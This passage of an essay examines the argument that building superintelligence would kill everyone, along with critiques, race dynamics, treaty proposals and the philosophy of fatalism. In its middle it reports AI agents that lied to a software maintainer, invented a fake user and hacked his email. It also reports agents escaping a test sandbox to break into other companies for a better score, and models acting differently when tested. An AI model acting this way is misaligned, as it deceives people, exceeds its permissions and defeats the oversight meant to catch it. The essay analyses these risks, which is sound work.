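In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who run the AI company Mechanize, make the most damaging charge against Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which is that it makes predictions about future superintelligences but no testable ones about earlier systems. They point out that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a model's friendliness is weak evidence of its goals, because its makers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu answer that a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the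 office might also be planning to poison everybody, but without specific evidence there is no reason to think so.

Barnett and colleagues also deny that the book's evidence supports its theory. In an online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares list cases of AI misbehaviour as signs of "alien drives", including a Claude model that resorted to blackmail, a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users, and Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that people also blackmail and flatter one another, and that the name Grok used refers to a human.

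Their criticism of the analogy with evolution is more technical. Natural selection can change only the genome, which holds far less information than a brain and nothing that a person learns. Training adjusts every weight in the network directly, so it resembles learning more than evolution. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably come to condemn it too. In that case, they argue, "You do get what you train for." MIRI accepts that training is much less random than natural selection, but argues that both find simple solutions first and build on them. The example of the child also may not carry over to AI, because human brains may be unusually good at absorbing the values of the people around them, and nobody knows whether a neural network generalises in the same way.

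The charge of unfalsifiability is partly right. Suppose that under one theory AIs are friendly, and under another they have alien goals but will behave well until they can win. If today's good behaviour is equally likely under both theories, observing it favours neither. The case for alien goals must then rest on the theoretical argument, which is a weak basis for near-certainty. But MIRI describes early systems as bad at deception, so people should catch some of them at it, and it predicted in 2025 that such problems would become more serious as AI became more capable. Yudkowsky has also made at least one prediction that turned out to be wrong. According to Collier, he expected AI to pass almost immediately from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein, but it has spent years in between.

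MIRI's prediction about deception has fared better. MIRI had argued that an AI pursuing a goal would treat people in its way as obstacles, and Christiano describes a 2026 incident in the same terms. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) gives his account of a test in which the UK AI Security Institute set a Claude agent a challenge. The agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the software's maintainer stood in its way, the agent lied to him and invented a second user to persuade him that the request was reasonable. It also hacked his email.

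The incident supports the claim that capable AIs pursue a task past the limits people would want, but it does not show that their ultimate goals are alien. People use fake supporters too, and Barnett and colleagues themselves expected AIs to keep finding illegitimate ways to score well, because existing systems already did.

Good behaviour in a test may also mean less than it seems to. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, quotes Christiano's warning that AI systems can detect when they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to suit the evaluator. If he is right, good test results will become less informative as models improve, which would support MIRI's last step more than anything in the book's appendix does.

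Good evidence about current systems can also be of little use in predicting future ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers most current models "pretty well aligned". He would probably trust the considered values of one of them, Claude 3 Opus, over those of an average person, but he is still very worried about later systems.

### One attempt or many

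Collier thinks the claim that developers get only one attempt depends on AI progressing suddenly from subhuman to superhuman. If progress is continuous, even if quick, they will get more than one chance to learn. Barnett and colleagues agree, and give Microsoft as an example of something between powerless and all-powerful, since nobody could easily shut it down but it could not take over the world. They expect AIs to spend time in that middle range, where people could observe failures and correct them. They add that OpenAI made its models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by fixing problems as they appeared.

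Yudkowsky denies that his argument needs a sudden jump in AI capability. In the online appendix to *If Anyone Builds It*, he and Soares imagine people trying to enslave a brood of dragons. They argue that it would matter little how slowly the dragons grew, because once mature they would "look at each other and nod and then roast you". *Contra Collier on IABIED* also disputes that slow progress would give people more than one attempt.

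However slowly AI improves, there will be a first time when it could take over if it tried, and nobody can rehearse that. But slow progress makes the last system before that point very similar to the first one after it, so success with the earlier system is better evidence about the later one. Similarly, a bridge that has carried 99 tonnes is a safer choice for carrying 100 than one that has carried only a bicycle. The comparison fails if the AI behaves well only because it knows it would lose, since it might then act differently once it could win. Slow progress therefore helps most if researchers can also detect when an AI is behaving well only for that reason.

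Events in 2026 have made a slow approach look less likely. Christiano believes if companies fully automate AI research, the following six months could bring more algorithmic progress than the decade or so since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. OpenAI has said this automation might be possible within 18 months. Christiano is very uncertain, and his forecast runs from several months to several years. Progress that fast could still be continuous in Collier's sense, but developers would have little time to study one system before they had the next.

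In a related objection, Kraus argues that people could use AIs to speed up alignment research, and he calls this perhaps the most important reason for optimism. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve alignment by itself would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people could not tell a correct solution from a wrong one. The second point seems too strong. People often check work they could not have produced, and they could use AIs for narrower jobs, such as finding errors in a proposal. But it is easier to check a mathematical proof than a claim about how an AI will behave once nobody can stop it.

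### Whether a misaligned AI would win

The third step also depends on the world's defences. Kraus points out that people could have stopped Sable, the fictional AI in the book's long story, at many points. Sable steals its own weights, gains access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic, and better security might have prevented each of these. Cheaper AIs could also watch a more powerful one for signs of plotting. By the time anyone builds a superintelligence, there may be billions of other capable AIs, some of which might help people resist it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people would not know how to keep those AIs on their side either, and that the AIs might cooperate with one another and leave humans out.

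Defenders would also have to agree on what was happening. Gibbs reports Christiano's concern that an AI could recruit human allies and create confusion while a government tried to shut it down, so that ordinary people could not tell whether the AI had gone rogue or the government was abusing its powers.

The story also assumes that people are very careless. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, yet its makers do no real safety testing and nobody suspects an AI when things go wrong. Kraus calls these assumptions unrealistic, and the UK institute's testing supports his view. But the Claude agent posted its malicious code during one of those tests, which shows that testing can go wrong too.

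These objections show that the thesis is too confident, not that building superintelligence with present methods would be safe. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* lists among the book's main premises that all existing plans to prevent extinction are clearly doomed. "Clearly" is hard to justify when specialists who fear the same outcome disagree about those plans. Kraus rightly notes that uncertainty does not excuse the companies either, because even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

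### How the thesis became "doom being inevitable"

Soon after the book came out, Zach Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism and is a trustee of the body that helps oversee Anthropic, wrote that he was grateful to Yudkowsky and Soares for drawing attention to AI safety. But he thought they were "wrong about doom being inevitable" and that presenting it as a foregone conclusion does not help to solve the problem. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* also describes them as believing that AI research will "inevitably" produce superintelligent machines that will "inevitably" kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues object to the conclusion that "AI will inevitably kill all humans with very high probability", wording that confuses "inevitable" with "very likely".

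This misdescribes the book. Truthdig quotes a line from it, "We're not here to tell you that you're doomed", and AI Frontiers reports that Yudkowsky and Soares chose the "if" in the title deliberately. The last part of the book describes how people dealt with earlier dangers, such as the depletion of the ozone layer, and what they would have to do about this one. Robinson may have meant only that doom would be uncertain even if somebody built superintelligence. He would then be disagreeing with the book's actual thesis, but he didn't mention the condition.

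His evidence has the same problem. He cited forecasts from 2022 in which AI researchers and people with strong forecasting records put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at roughly 0.4–3%. These are overall probabilities, so a forecaster could accept the book's thesis and still estimate 3% if she thought superintelligence very unlikely this century. He also argued that certainty about doom reduces all the potential benefits of AI to zero. But MIRI wants people to have those benefits later, once they can build the technology safely.

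The wording invites some of the confusion. Any one of many companies or governments could satisfy the condition "if anyone builds it," and most readers know that several are trying. Readers who already believe that one will succeed can easily take the title as a prediction. The title also leaves out the clause about present methods, so it seems to rule out learning to build superintelligence safely. Soares uses the same short form in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, where he writes of the AI companies, "If they get there, everyone dies." He defends plain language, arguing that people will not stop a reckless race unless they know about it.

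The publishers of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* were clearer that catastrophe could be avoided. The British publisher advertised the book with the words "it's not too late to change course", and the American one told buyers that superhuman AI "will end humanity unless we change course".

Yudkowsky has done more than the title to encourage the fatalistic reading. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky once told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced, ostensibly as a joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". He wrote that survival was "unattainable" because humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem "or even try very hard". That was a prediction about what people would do, much like the collapsologists' prediction that nobody would change course. Readers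 who remembered it had some reason to think he considered the matter settled. By 2025 he was asking people to prove that prediction wrong. In *Yudkowsky and Soares Announce Major New Book* (2025), MIRI asked supporters to order copies early, hoping that the issue would become something people could talk about and that "humanity decides not to die".

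## Whether the building of superintelligence can be stopped

Yudkowsky and Soares make a conditional claim, but one more premise turns it into an unconditional one:

1. If anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, everyone will die.
2. Someone will build superintelligence with present methods.
3. Therefore everyone will die.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts the first premise and hopes to avoid the conclusion has to reject the second.

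If the second premise is only a forecast of what people will do, the conclusion is only a forecast too. Showing that catastrophe is inevitable requires the stronger premise that nothing anyone can do will stop superintelligence from being built.

The second premise would also be false if governments delayed superintelligence only until researchers had solved alignment, as MIRI proposes. Many arguments for inevitability show at most that somebody will build it eventually, which doesn't rule out such a delay.

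### Why companies and countries race

People who think that nobody can stop building superintelligence usually cite competition. In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,200 signed. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories said that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any company from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma.

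In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. The table gives invented scores for a company with one rival. The company's leaders think superintelligence would be safe in the first two columns of scores, and that it would have an even chance of killing everyone in the last two. Extinction scores 0, so every outcome in which somebody builds superintelligence scores half as much there.

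| | Safe, rival holds back | Safe, rival races | 50% risk, rival holds back | 50% risk, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company holds back | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Company races | 5 | 2 | 2.5 | 1 |

If superintelligence is safe, a company should race whatever its rival does. If the risk of extinction is 50%, it should race only if its rival does, so both companies would be willing to stop if each could trust the other to stop too. With these scores, a company should switch from the first strategy to the second at a risk of 40%, but extinction is scored as only slightly worse than losing the race. If extinction scored −45, the switch would come at 4%.

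Some industry leaders have given estimates well above 4%. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10–25%, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They also report that Elon Musk has indicated he is in the race because he thinks it would go ahead without him. People who hold these views have a reason to stop if others will. But an executive who thinks the risk is tiny, or that his own company would build superintelligence more safely than its rivals, still has a reason to race.

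Countries face the same problem. Scher and his colleagues, who work at MIRI and want a halt, estimate that the United States would gain only about six months by pausing alone before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China also paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. A single holdout also matters more than it does in climate policy, where one country's emissions do limited damage. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, superintelligence built by any one developer would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

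Investment in AI makes stopping its development even harder. Axios reports that about 40% of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI. A government that halted development might cause an immediate crash, and voters would never see the disaster it had prevented.

Costs are also falling. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train an AI to a given level of ability drops by a factor of three each year. A system that takes 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train today would, after *n* years, take:

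10²⁴ ÷ 3ⁿ

This figure falls to about 4 × 10²¹ operations after five years and about 2 × 10¹⁹ after ten. Inspectors would have to watch ever smaller groups of chips, until ordinary consumer computers became dangerous. This is a strong argument that controls on computing power alone could not last for ever, but a weaker argument against a delay, because the computation needed falls largely through research that governments could restrict, and because nobody knows how much a superintelligence needs.

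Attempts to slow AI down can also backfire. Landau-Taylor (2025) argues in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* that activists who feared AI have so far only accelerated it. There is some support for this, since people who worried about unsafe AI helped to found both OpenAI and Anthropic. But they were trying to build AI more safely than others would, so their failure is weak evidence about whether an attempt to stop everyone at once would work.

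### People who welcome succession

Some people who think nobody can stop superintelligence welcome it. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, expects AI to succeed humanity as the leading form of intelligence. In a 2023 talk, he urged people to prepare for this succession and not to fear it.

In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued in four steps that succession to AIs or AI-enhanced humans is inevitable. First, no government or organisation gives humanity a single view of how to run the world. Second, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works. Third, they will not stop at the human level. Fourth, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He suggested that people could think of the AIs as their offspring and take pride in them.

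In the third step, Sutton assumes most of what he needs to prove. Only the first step supports it, and countries can agree on a narrow limit without agreeing on how to run the world. In 1963, for example, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Even if all four steps are right, Sutton's "eventually" leaves time to solve alignment first. When he compares AIs to children, Sutton also assumes that AIs would carry on something people value. But Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI built with present methods to want things that have no value to anyone else.

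### How a belief in inevitability could make itself true

Claims like Sutton's have a long history. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the modern version to Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist who wrote in 1983 that a technological "singularity" was bound to come. In 1993 Vinge gave three reasons: technology keeps accelerating, intelligent machines will design better ones, and people will stop at nothing to get them first. The inventor Ray Kurzweil called the merger of human and machine intelligence "destiny". In 2021 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called the future "unstoppable".

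Fisher and Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, think claims that superintelligence is coming carry a heavy burden of proof. Anyone who makes them has to show that intelligence does not require biology, that long-run historical trends will continue, and that technology will keep growing exponentially, and has to be certain of all three to call the outcome inevitable. They cite some contrary evidence from economists that new ideas are getting harder to find, with research productivity perhaps halving every 13 years.

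Fisher and Severini were writing in January 2025, and the sceptics' case in that debate has since weakened. By June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code, according to Axios. But Fisher and Severini's most interesting argument doesn't depend on the sceptics being right. They argue that people who think advanced AI is coming anyway feel great pressure to build it first, and that if its arrival does become inevitable, this will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

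The right-hand side of the table shows how this could happen. A company that expects its rival to race will race too, which confirms what the rival expected. In Dupuy's example, Jonah's prophecy led people to prevent the destruction it foretold, whereas the prediction that someone will build superintelligence can lead people to build it. But when leaders think the risk is high enough, the prediction that everyone will hold back can also come true if they all believe it. On this account, a chief executive who publicly calls superintelligence unstoppable influences which of the two outcomes occurs.

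Fisher and Severini support this with history and reasoning, but don't measure how much the belief has affected anyone's decisions. A study of policy documents by Bareis and Katzenbach offers a little more evidence. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, summarise its finding that China, the United States, France and Germany all present AI as an inevitable and disruptive force. Bareis and Katzenbach describe a "lock-in" effect, in which investments must produce returns and promises must be kept. This is lock-in only in a loose sense, and it doesn't show that these governments would have spent less if they had used different language. Companies also expect AI to make them rich, and persuading them that superintelligence is avoidable wouldn't remove that motive.

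Oldenburg and Papyshev accuse AI pessimists of the same determinism, using MIRI's *The Problem* as their example. The charge is fair to some pessimists, but MIRI is an odd example because Oldenburg and Papyshev themselves describe it as calling for countries to halt or strictly regulate AI development. That would be pointless if the course of that development were fixed.

### Chips and the nuclear precedent

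The AI researcher David Krueger founded the organisation Evitable to oppose the belief that nobody can stop superintelligence. He wants to inform and organise the public, and thinks the barriers to stopping it are political, not technical. Building more powerful AI takes enormous investment, government support and advanced chips from a concentrated supply chain. Krueger proposes that governments get rid of the most advanced chips and the factories that make them, and check that other governments have done the same, though he doesn't claim that they will.

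Training the most capable AIs takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, so the supply chain is a good place to apply pressure. But many chips are already in use around the world. Scher and colleagues point out that controlling new ones would not be enough, because the danger comes from the total number of unmonitored chips, however small their share of the world's supply.

Krueger also appeals to the history of nuclear weapons, which have spread only gradually. But governments agreed to limit them only after the first bombs existed. The United States built the first one partly because it feared that Germany would do so first, which looks more like the present AI race than the later treaties do. Krueger answers that it may be easier to find the political will to stop something that doesn't exist yet. He asks how the United States would have reacted if North Korea had been trying to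 build the world's first nuclear weapon. It would surely have tried to prevent it, but American companies are among the leaders in AI, so this time the United States would have to stop its own companies.

Nuclear weapons are also easier to detect. Instruments on the other side of the world can pick up a nuclear test, whereas a programmer can improve a training method without anyone outside the room noticing. But using that method at the largest scale still requires a data centre, which is expensive to build and draws a great deal of power. The nuclear precedent therefore gives more reason to think that hardware can be controlled than that training methods can.

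### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues have written a treaty that tries to control both. The United States and China would lead a coalition and recruit other countries, with sanctions for those that refused. These are its main terms:

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
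| Training below 10²² operations | Allowed without approval |
| Chips | No more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common AI chip, outside monitored sites (about $500,000 worth in 2025) |
| Research | No work that advances general AI or makes the agreement harder to verify; exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars |
| Enforcement | Export controls, diplomacy and sanctions, then other ways of disrupting a dangerous project |
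| Duration | Until conditions are safe, for example after years of proven success in alignment research |

The limits are strict. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train its R1 model, four times what the treaty would allow. People could keep using existing models but could not train another on that scale. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

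The reason for banning research is that it reduces the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. The upper threshold is 100 times the lower one, and if research continued to bring a threefold improvement each year, it would close that gap in about 4.2 years. A developer could then reach a forbidden level of ability with a training run that needed no approval. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the Transformer design alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about 7.2, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

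Controlling research looks like the weakest part of the plan, because researchers can work in secret with little equipment and one discovery could undermine the thresholds. Scher and colleagues reply that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could keep track of them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. These methods might detect a large programme but are less likely to detect a small group with a good idea, although the group would still need somewhere to test it.

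Chips are easier to count than ideas, but China and the United States would each suspect the other of hiding chips. The draft relies on inspections, supply records, electricity use and spying to find hidden chips. A country could also break the agreement openly. It might then move quickly toward superintelligence, because the draft lets countries keep their chips. If it had to rebuild its chips and factories first, as it would under Krueger's proposal, it might need a decade or more. That proposal is safer in this respect, but governments would find it harder to accept.

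The draft may also go out of date. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it would work if governments adopted it then, and they meant it to take effect before AI could automate AI research. After that point, they say, governments would have to control how people use existing AIs as well as how they train new ones. In June 2026 Anthropic warned that AI might be approaching the ability to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. A treaty signed now might therefore need much more intrusive rules than the draft contains.

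The halt might also have to last for decades. An agreement with a 1% chance of failing each year would have a 74% chance of lasting 30 years (0.99³⁰). If the yearly chance were 5%, that would fall to 21%. An agreement that failed after 20 years would still have given researchers 20 more years to work on alignment, and Scher and colleagues accept that even a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially.

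They admit that governments do not yet have the will to sign such an agreement. An earlier MIRI paper, Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), suggests a way to begin without it. The paper distinguishes a halt from an "off switch", the technology, laws and institutions that would let governments halt AI development if they decided to. (This is Peter Barnett, not the Barnett who helps run Mechanize.) People who disagree about the danger could agree to build the switch. "Pacing the Frontier" asks for something similar but doesn't call for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes. The risk is that governments build the switch and then argue about whether to use it until it is too late.

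Barnett and Scher also consider whether countries could slow AI development by threatening to sabotage one another's projects. This would require much less trust than a treaty. But each country would need to see what the others were building, and Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high.

### What companies and governments did in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. The following month, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. It had also introduced monitoring that used about 20% as much computing power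 as the activity being monitored.

OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October after 11 days. The company said it expected to have to "hit pause" again, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

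These pauses count against the claim that no company can ever slow down alone. OpenAI accepted delays and large costs without waiting for its rivals to do the same. But it was fixing particular security problems and always meant to resume. A company with a lead of a few months can lose two weeks and stay ahead, so a pause of that length is little evidence of whether it would give up two years.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. In June it became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. In August it said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) says that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is stopping.

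Anthropic's record is consistent with a company that would hold back if its rivals did, but also with one that finds it easy to support a pause nobody has arranged. Anthropic could show which description is right by agreeing to let outsiders verify that it had slowed down. In September, state lawmakers asked the leading companies to do this. In a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), they called for a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" to hold back development until safety work had overtaken it. According to a press release from the California State Senate, the companies would negotiate the framework together and independent third parties would verify it. This could give American companies the assurance they lack about one another, but it would not reassure them about Chinese companies that stayed out.

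Axios reports that the US government also took on an unprecedented role as the industry's gatekeeper after Anthropic revealed in April that its Claude Mythos model could find and exploit hidden flaws in widely used software. By August there was a federal review process, but it was voluntary and the government had not published the details. Officials who can delay a model's release have some leverage over its developer. But controlling releases doesn't stop anyone from building a dangerous model, and a model can do harm before it is released, as when OpenAI's agents broke into other companies during testing. The limits in MIRI's draft apply to training for a similar reason.

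American voters might support more. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 65% of 1,330 US adults surveyed early in 2026 said the government had done too little to regulate AI. That view was shared by 53% of Republicans and 43% of people who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country. Only 17% of all respondents expected a positive effect over the next decade. But the report doesn't give the share who would support a halt, and someone who wants stricter rules on chatbots may not want a halt. More directly, tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public strongly supports it. Because those people chose to sign, their number is weak evidence of what the public as a whole thinks.

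The second premise is therefore plausible as a forecast, since the leading companies are still building and no government has agreed to stop them. But the case for inevitability is weak. A few companies do most of the work, they depend on equipment that governments can find, and two governments could stop most of it. Those governments have strong reasons not to, but their reasons could change, especially after an accident that frightened both.

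### "We've run out of time"

Some AI pessimists now sound as though they have accepted the second premise. In *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, published in The Atlantic in August 2025, Wong (2025) wrote that they were "tilting closer and closer to a sort of fatalism". Nate Soares had told him that he doesn't put money into his 401(k) retirement account because "I just don't expect the world to be around". Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, gave a similar reason. He expected AI to have automated everything by the time he could draw on any savings, "if we're around".

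Wong also quotes Soares as saying, "We've run out of time", and the rest of the sentence makes clear that he meant time to put sufficient technological safeguards in place while the industry moves so fast. Quoted alone, the words sound like a claim that extinction is now certain. Soares had given up on making superintelligence safe at the present pace, but not on stopping it. He told Wong that it is silly to talk about seat belts when you are driving towards a cliff, a situation in which the sensible thing to do is brake. He also said he was focusing more on raising awareness than on research, and he was about to publish a book urging people to change course.

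Soares's remark about retirement is gloomier. It suggests that he expects the campaign to fail, and a person who expects to fail may eventually stop trying. But people can reasonably plan their savings around a forecast while working to prevent what it predicts, and Soares was still making his case in public in 2026. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, summarises his case as a warning about what will almost certainly happen "if we keep going down the path we're on".

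Others were less gloomy than Wong's article suggests. *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* reports that prominent people who worry about AI were still committed to their cause when interviewed. Some were relieved that human-level AI seemed further away than they had thought, and the researcher Jeffrey Ladish said, "Thank God we have more time". Events in 2026 have removed much of the reason for that relief. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the AI 2027 forecast, complained instead that AI policy seemed to be getting worse, which makes most sense if he thinks policy could still change the outcome.

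## Whether a reason to act survives pessimism

Soares seems to expect his campaign to fail, but he campaigns anyway. A person can have an excellent reason to act but lack the energy, so whether his choice makes sense is a separate question from whether pessimism discourages people. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about whether a settled future would make action pointless.

### The Idle Argument

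Cicero's *De Fato* ("On Fate"), written in 44 BC and quoted here from H. Rackham's 1942 translation, describes an argument addressed to someone who is ill:

1. If fate has decided that you will recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If fate has decided that you will not recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. Fate has decided one or the other.
4. Therefore there is no point in calling a doctor.

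Philosophers called this the Idle Argument, because anyone who accepted it would do nothing. The argument doesn't depend on fate, since Cicero points out that "it has always been true" can replace "fate has decided" without changing the meaning. A modern version would be that humanity either will or will not survive AI, so campaigning about it is pointless, but the same reasoning would make it pointless to look before crossing the road.

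Chrysippus, a Stoic philosopher of the third century BC, believed in fate but rejected the argument. He said that some facts are simple. If Socrates is fated to die on a certain day, he will die that day whatever he does. Other facts are complex, because they depend on something else happening too. If Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, he must still sleep with a woman, and if Milo is fated to wrestle at Olympia, he must still have an opponent. Recovery may be complex in the same way, since you may be fated both to call the doctor and to recover as a result.

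According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this reply "seems exactly right", although it is much less clear where a general version of the argument that doesn't mention fate goes wrong. One plausible diagnosis is that "you will recover" describes what will happen given what people actually do, and leaves open what would have happened if they had acted differently.

Chrysippus's reply also applies to bad outcomes. Someone could predict, correctly and with certainty, that governments will do nothing about superintelligence and that everyone will die, even though a treaty would have saved them. The same goes for the collapsologists' forecast that people will not change course.

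But the reply doesn't show that the doctor can cure the patient. If the illness has no treatment, the patient's death is a simple fact, like the day of Socrates' death. Chrysippus accepts that there are simple facts, and Bendell can say that societal collapse is one of them. Settling whether Bendell is right takes evidence about the climate, food supplies and how governments behave, as well as logic.

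The reply also doesn't show that the patient is free to call the doctor. Carneades, a later critic of the Stoics, argued that if earlier causes produce everything, then everything is necessary and nothing is in our power. He thought it obvious that something is in our power, so he concluded that not everything happens by fate. Cicero thought that Chrysippus wanted a compromise but ended up supporting necessity against his will. Chrysippus did not accept fate as an excuse. The Roman writer Aulus Gellius reports in *Noctes Atticae* that Chrysippus compared people who used it that way to criminals taking refuge in a shrine.

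This older dispute about free will matters little for climate change or AI. If the mere existence of earlier causes took away people's reasons to act, optimists would have no reason to act either, and nobody would have a reason to buy food. Climate and AI pessimists make the narrower claim that particular actions cannot change particular outcomes.

### Why the difference matters more than the odds

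A reason to act depends on the difference the action makes, not on how likely the bad outcome is. If action *a* would make a catastrophe X less likely, the gain is:

P(X | *a* not taken) − P(X | *a* taken)

An operation that lowers a patient's risk of death from 95% to 85% is worth as much as one that lowers it from 15% to 5%, because each saves ten patients in a hundred. The first patient will probably die even with the operation, but that is no reason to refuse it. A high risk also leaves more room for improvement, since a risk of 3% cannot fall by ten points.

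The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose there is a 0.9 probability that somebody builds superintelligence and, if so, a 0.9 probability that it causes doom. Assuming as before that there is no AI doom otherwise, the total is:

P(doom) = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

If a campaign to stop superintelligence cuts the first factor to 0.85, the total falls to 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.765. Alignment research that cuts the second factor to 0.85 has the same effect. Either way, the probability of doom falls by 4.5 percentage points, though doom remains much more likely than not. With 8.3 billion people alive, that reduction saves about 370 million lives on average.

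Reducing one factor lowers the total more when the other is larger. If superintelligence had only a 0.1 probability of causing doom, the same campaign would cut the total from 0.09 to 0.085, a gain of half a percentage point. Someone who thinks superintelligence is nine times as dangerous therefore gains nine times as much from the campaign. Likewise, the more certain people are that somebody will build it, the more they gain by making it safe.

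If somebody will build superintelligence whatever anyone does, the first factor is fixed at 1, so a campaign to stop it does not lower the risk. The risk is then 0.9, and alignment research that cuts the second factor to 0.85 lowers it by five percentage points, slightly more than before. If superintelligence will cause doom whatever anyone does to make it safe, alignment research does not lower the risk, and the campaign lowers it by five points. If neither factor can change, both the campaign and the research are pointless.

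Efforts to change a probability can be futile even when it is below 1. If the probability of building the AI stayed at 0.9 whatever campaigners did, they would gain nothing by trying to change it.

Kraus considers two questions about the second factor unsettled: how hard alignment is, and whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. If he is right, nobody can yet say that this factor is fixed at 1, and people could lower it by improving defences as well as alignment.

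The two factors can also affect each other. Suppose alignment research cuts the second factor to 0.85 but reassures people so much that the probability of building rises from 0.9 to 0.96. The product is then 0.816, slightly worse than before the research. If the probability of building rose above about 0.953, the increase would more than cancel the benefit. People who want to know whether their work helps have to estimate its effect on the product of both factors, not only on the factor they are trying to improve.

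### Where pessimism does weaken a reason

The odds still matter when an effort can succeed only if other things go well too, as is often the case. Suppose a treaty needs both the United States and China, and there is only a 2% chance that China would sign. If neither country influences the other, campaigners who raise the chance of an American signature by ten percentage points raise the chance of a treaty by only 0.2 points. Pessimism about China is a good reason for them to expect little from their campaign, or to work on China instead.

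The same problem affects individuals. Suppose one campaigner lowers the probability that somebody builds superintelligence by one in ten million. Multiplying that by 0.9 and by 8.3 billion gives about 750 lives saved on average, an enormous effect for one person's work. But nobody can tell whether the reduction is one in ten million or one in ten billion, or be sure that the campaign doesn't backfire. So someone who prefers to help in ways whose results she can see isn't necessarily miscalculating.

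In his 2022 "death with dignity" post, Yudkowsky recommended working for survival even at very low odds. He measured progress on a logarithmic scale, so doubling the odds of survival counted as the same progress however small they were. But doubling odds of one to a thousand adds only a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of survival, whereas doubling even odds adds about 17 points.

People can also be unsure whether an outcome is inevitable. Someone who is 95% sure that superintelligence can't be stopped should expect a campaign to bring a twentieth of the gain it would bring if stopping were possible. In the example above, that is about 0.2 points instead of 4.5, which is still a lot. Bendell reasons in a similar way about the belief that climate change will soon make humanity extinct. That belief helps him concentrate on "truth, love and joy in the now", but it can also make him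 lose interest in planning. He always comes back to the thought that "we do not know", and that ignoring the future because it is unlikely to matter might backfire, which he could also say about the collapse he calls inevitable.

### When the disaster is certain but its size is not

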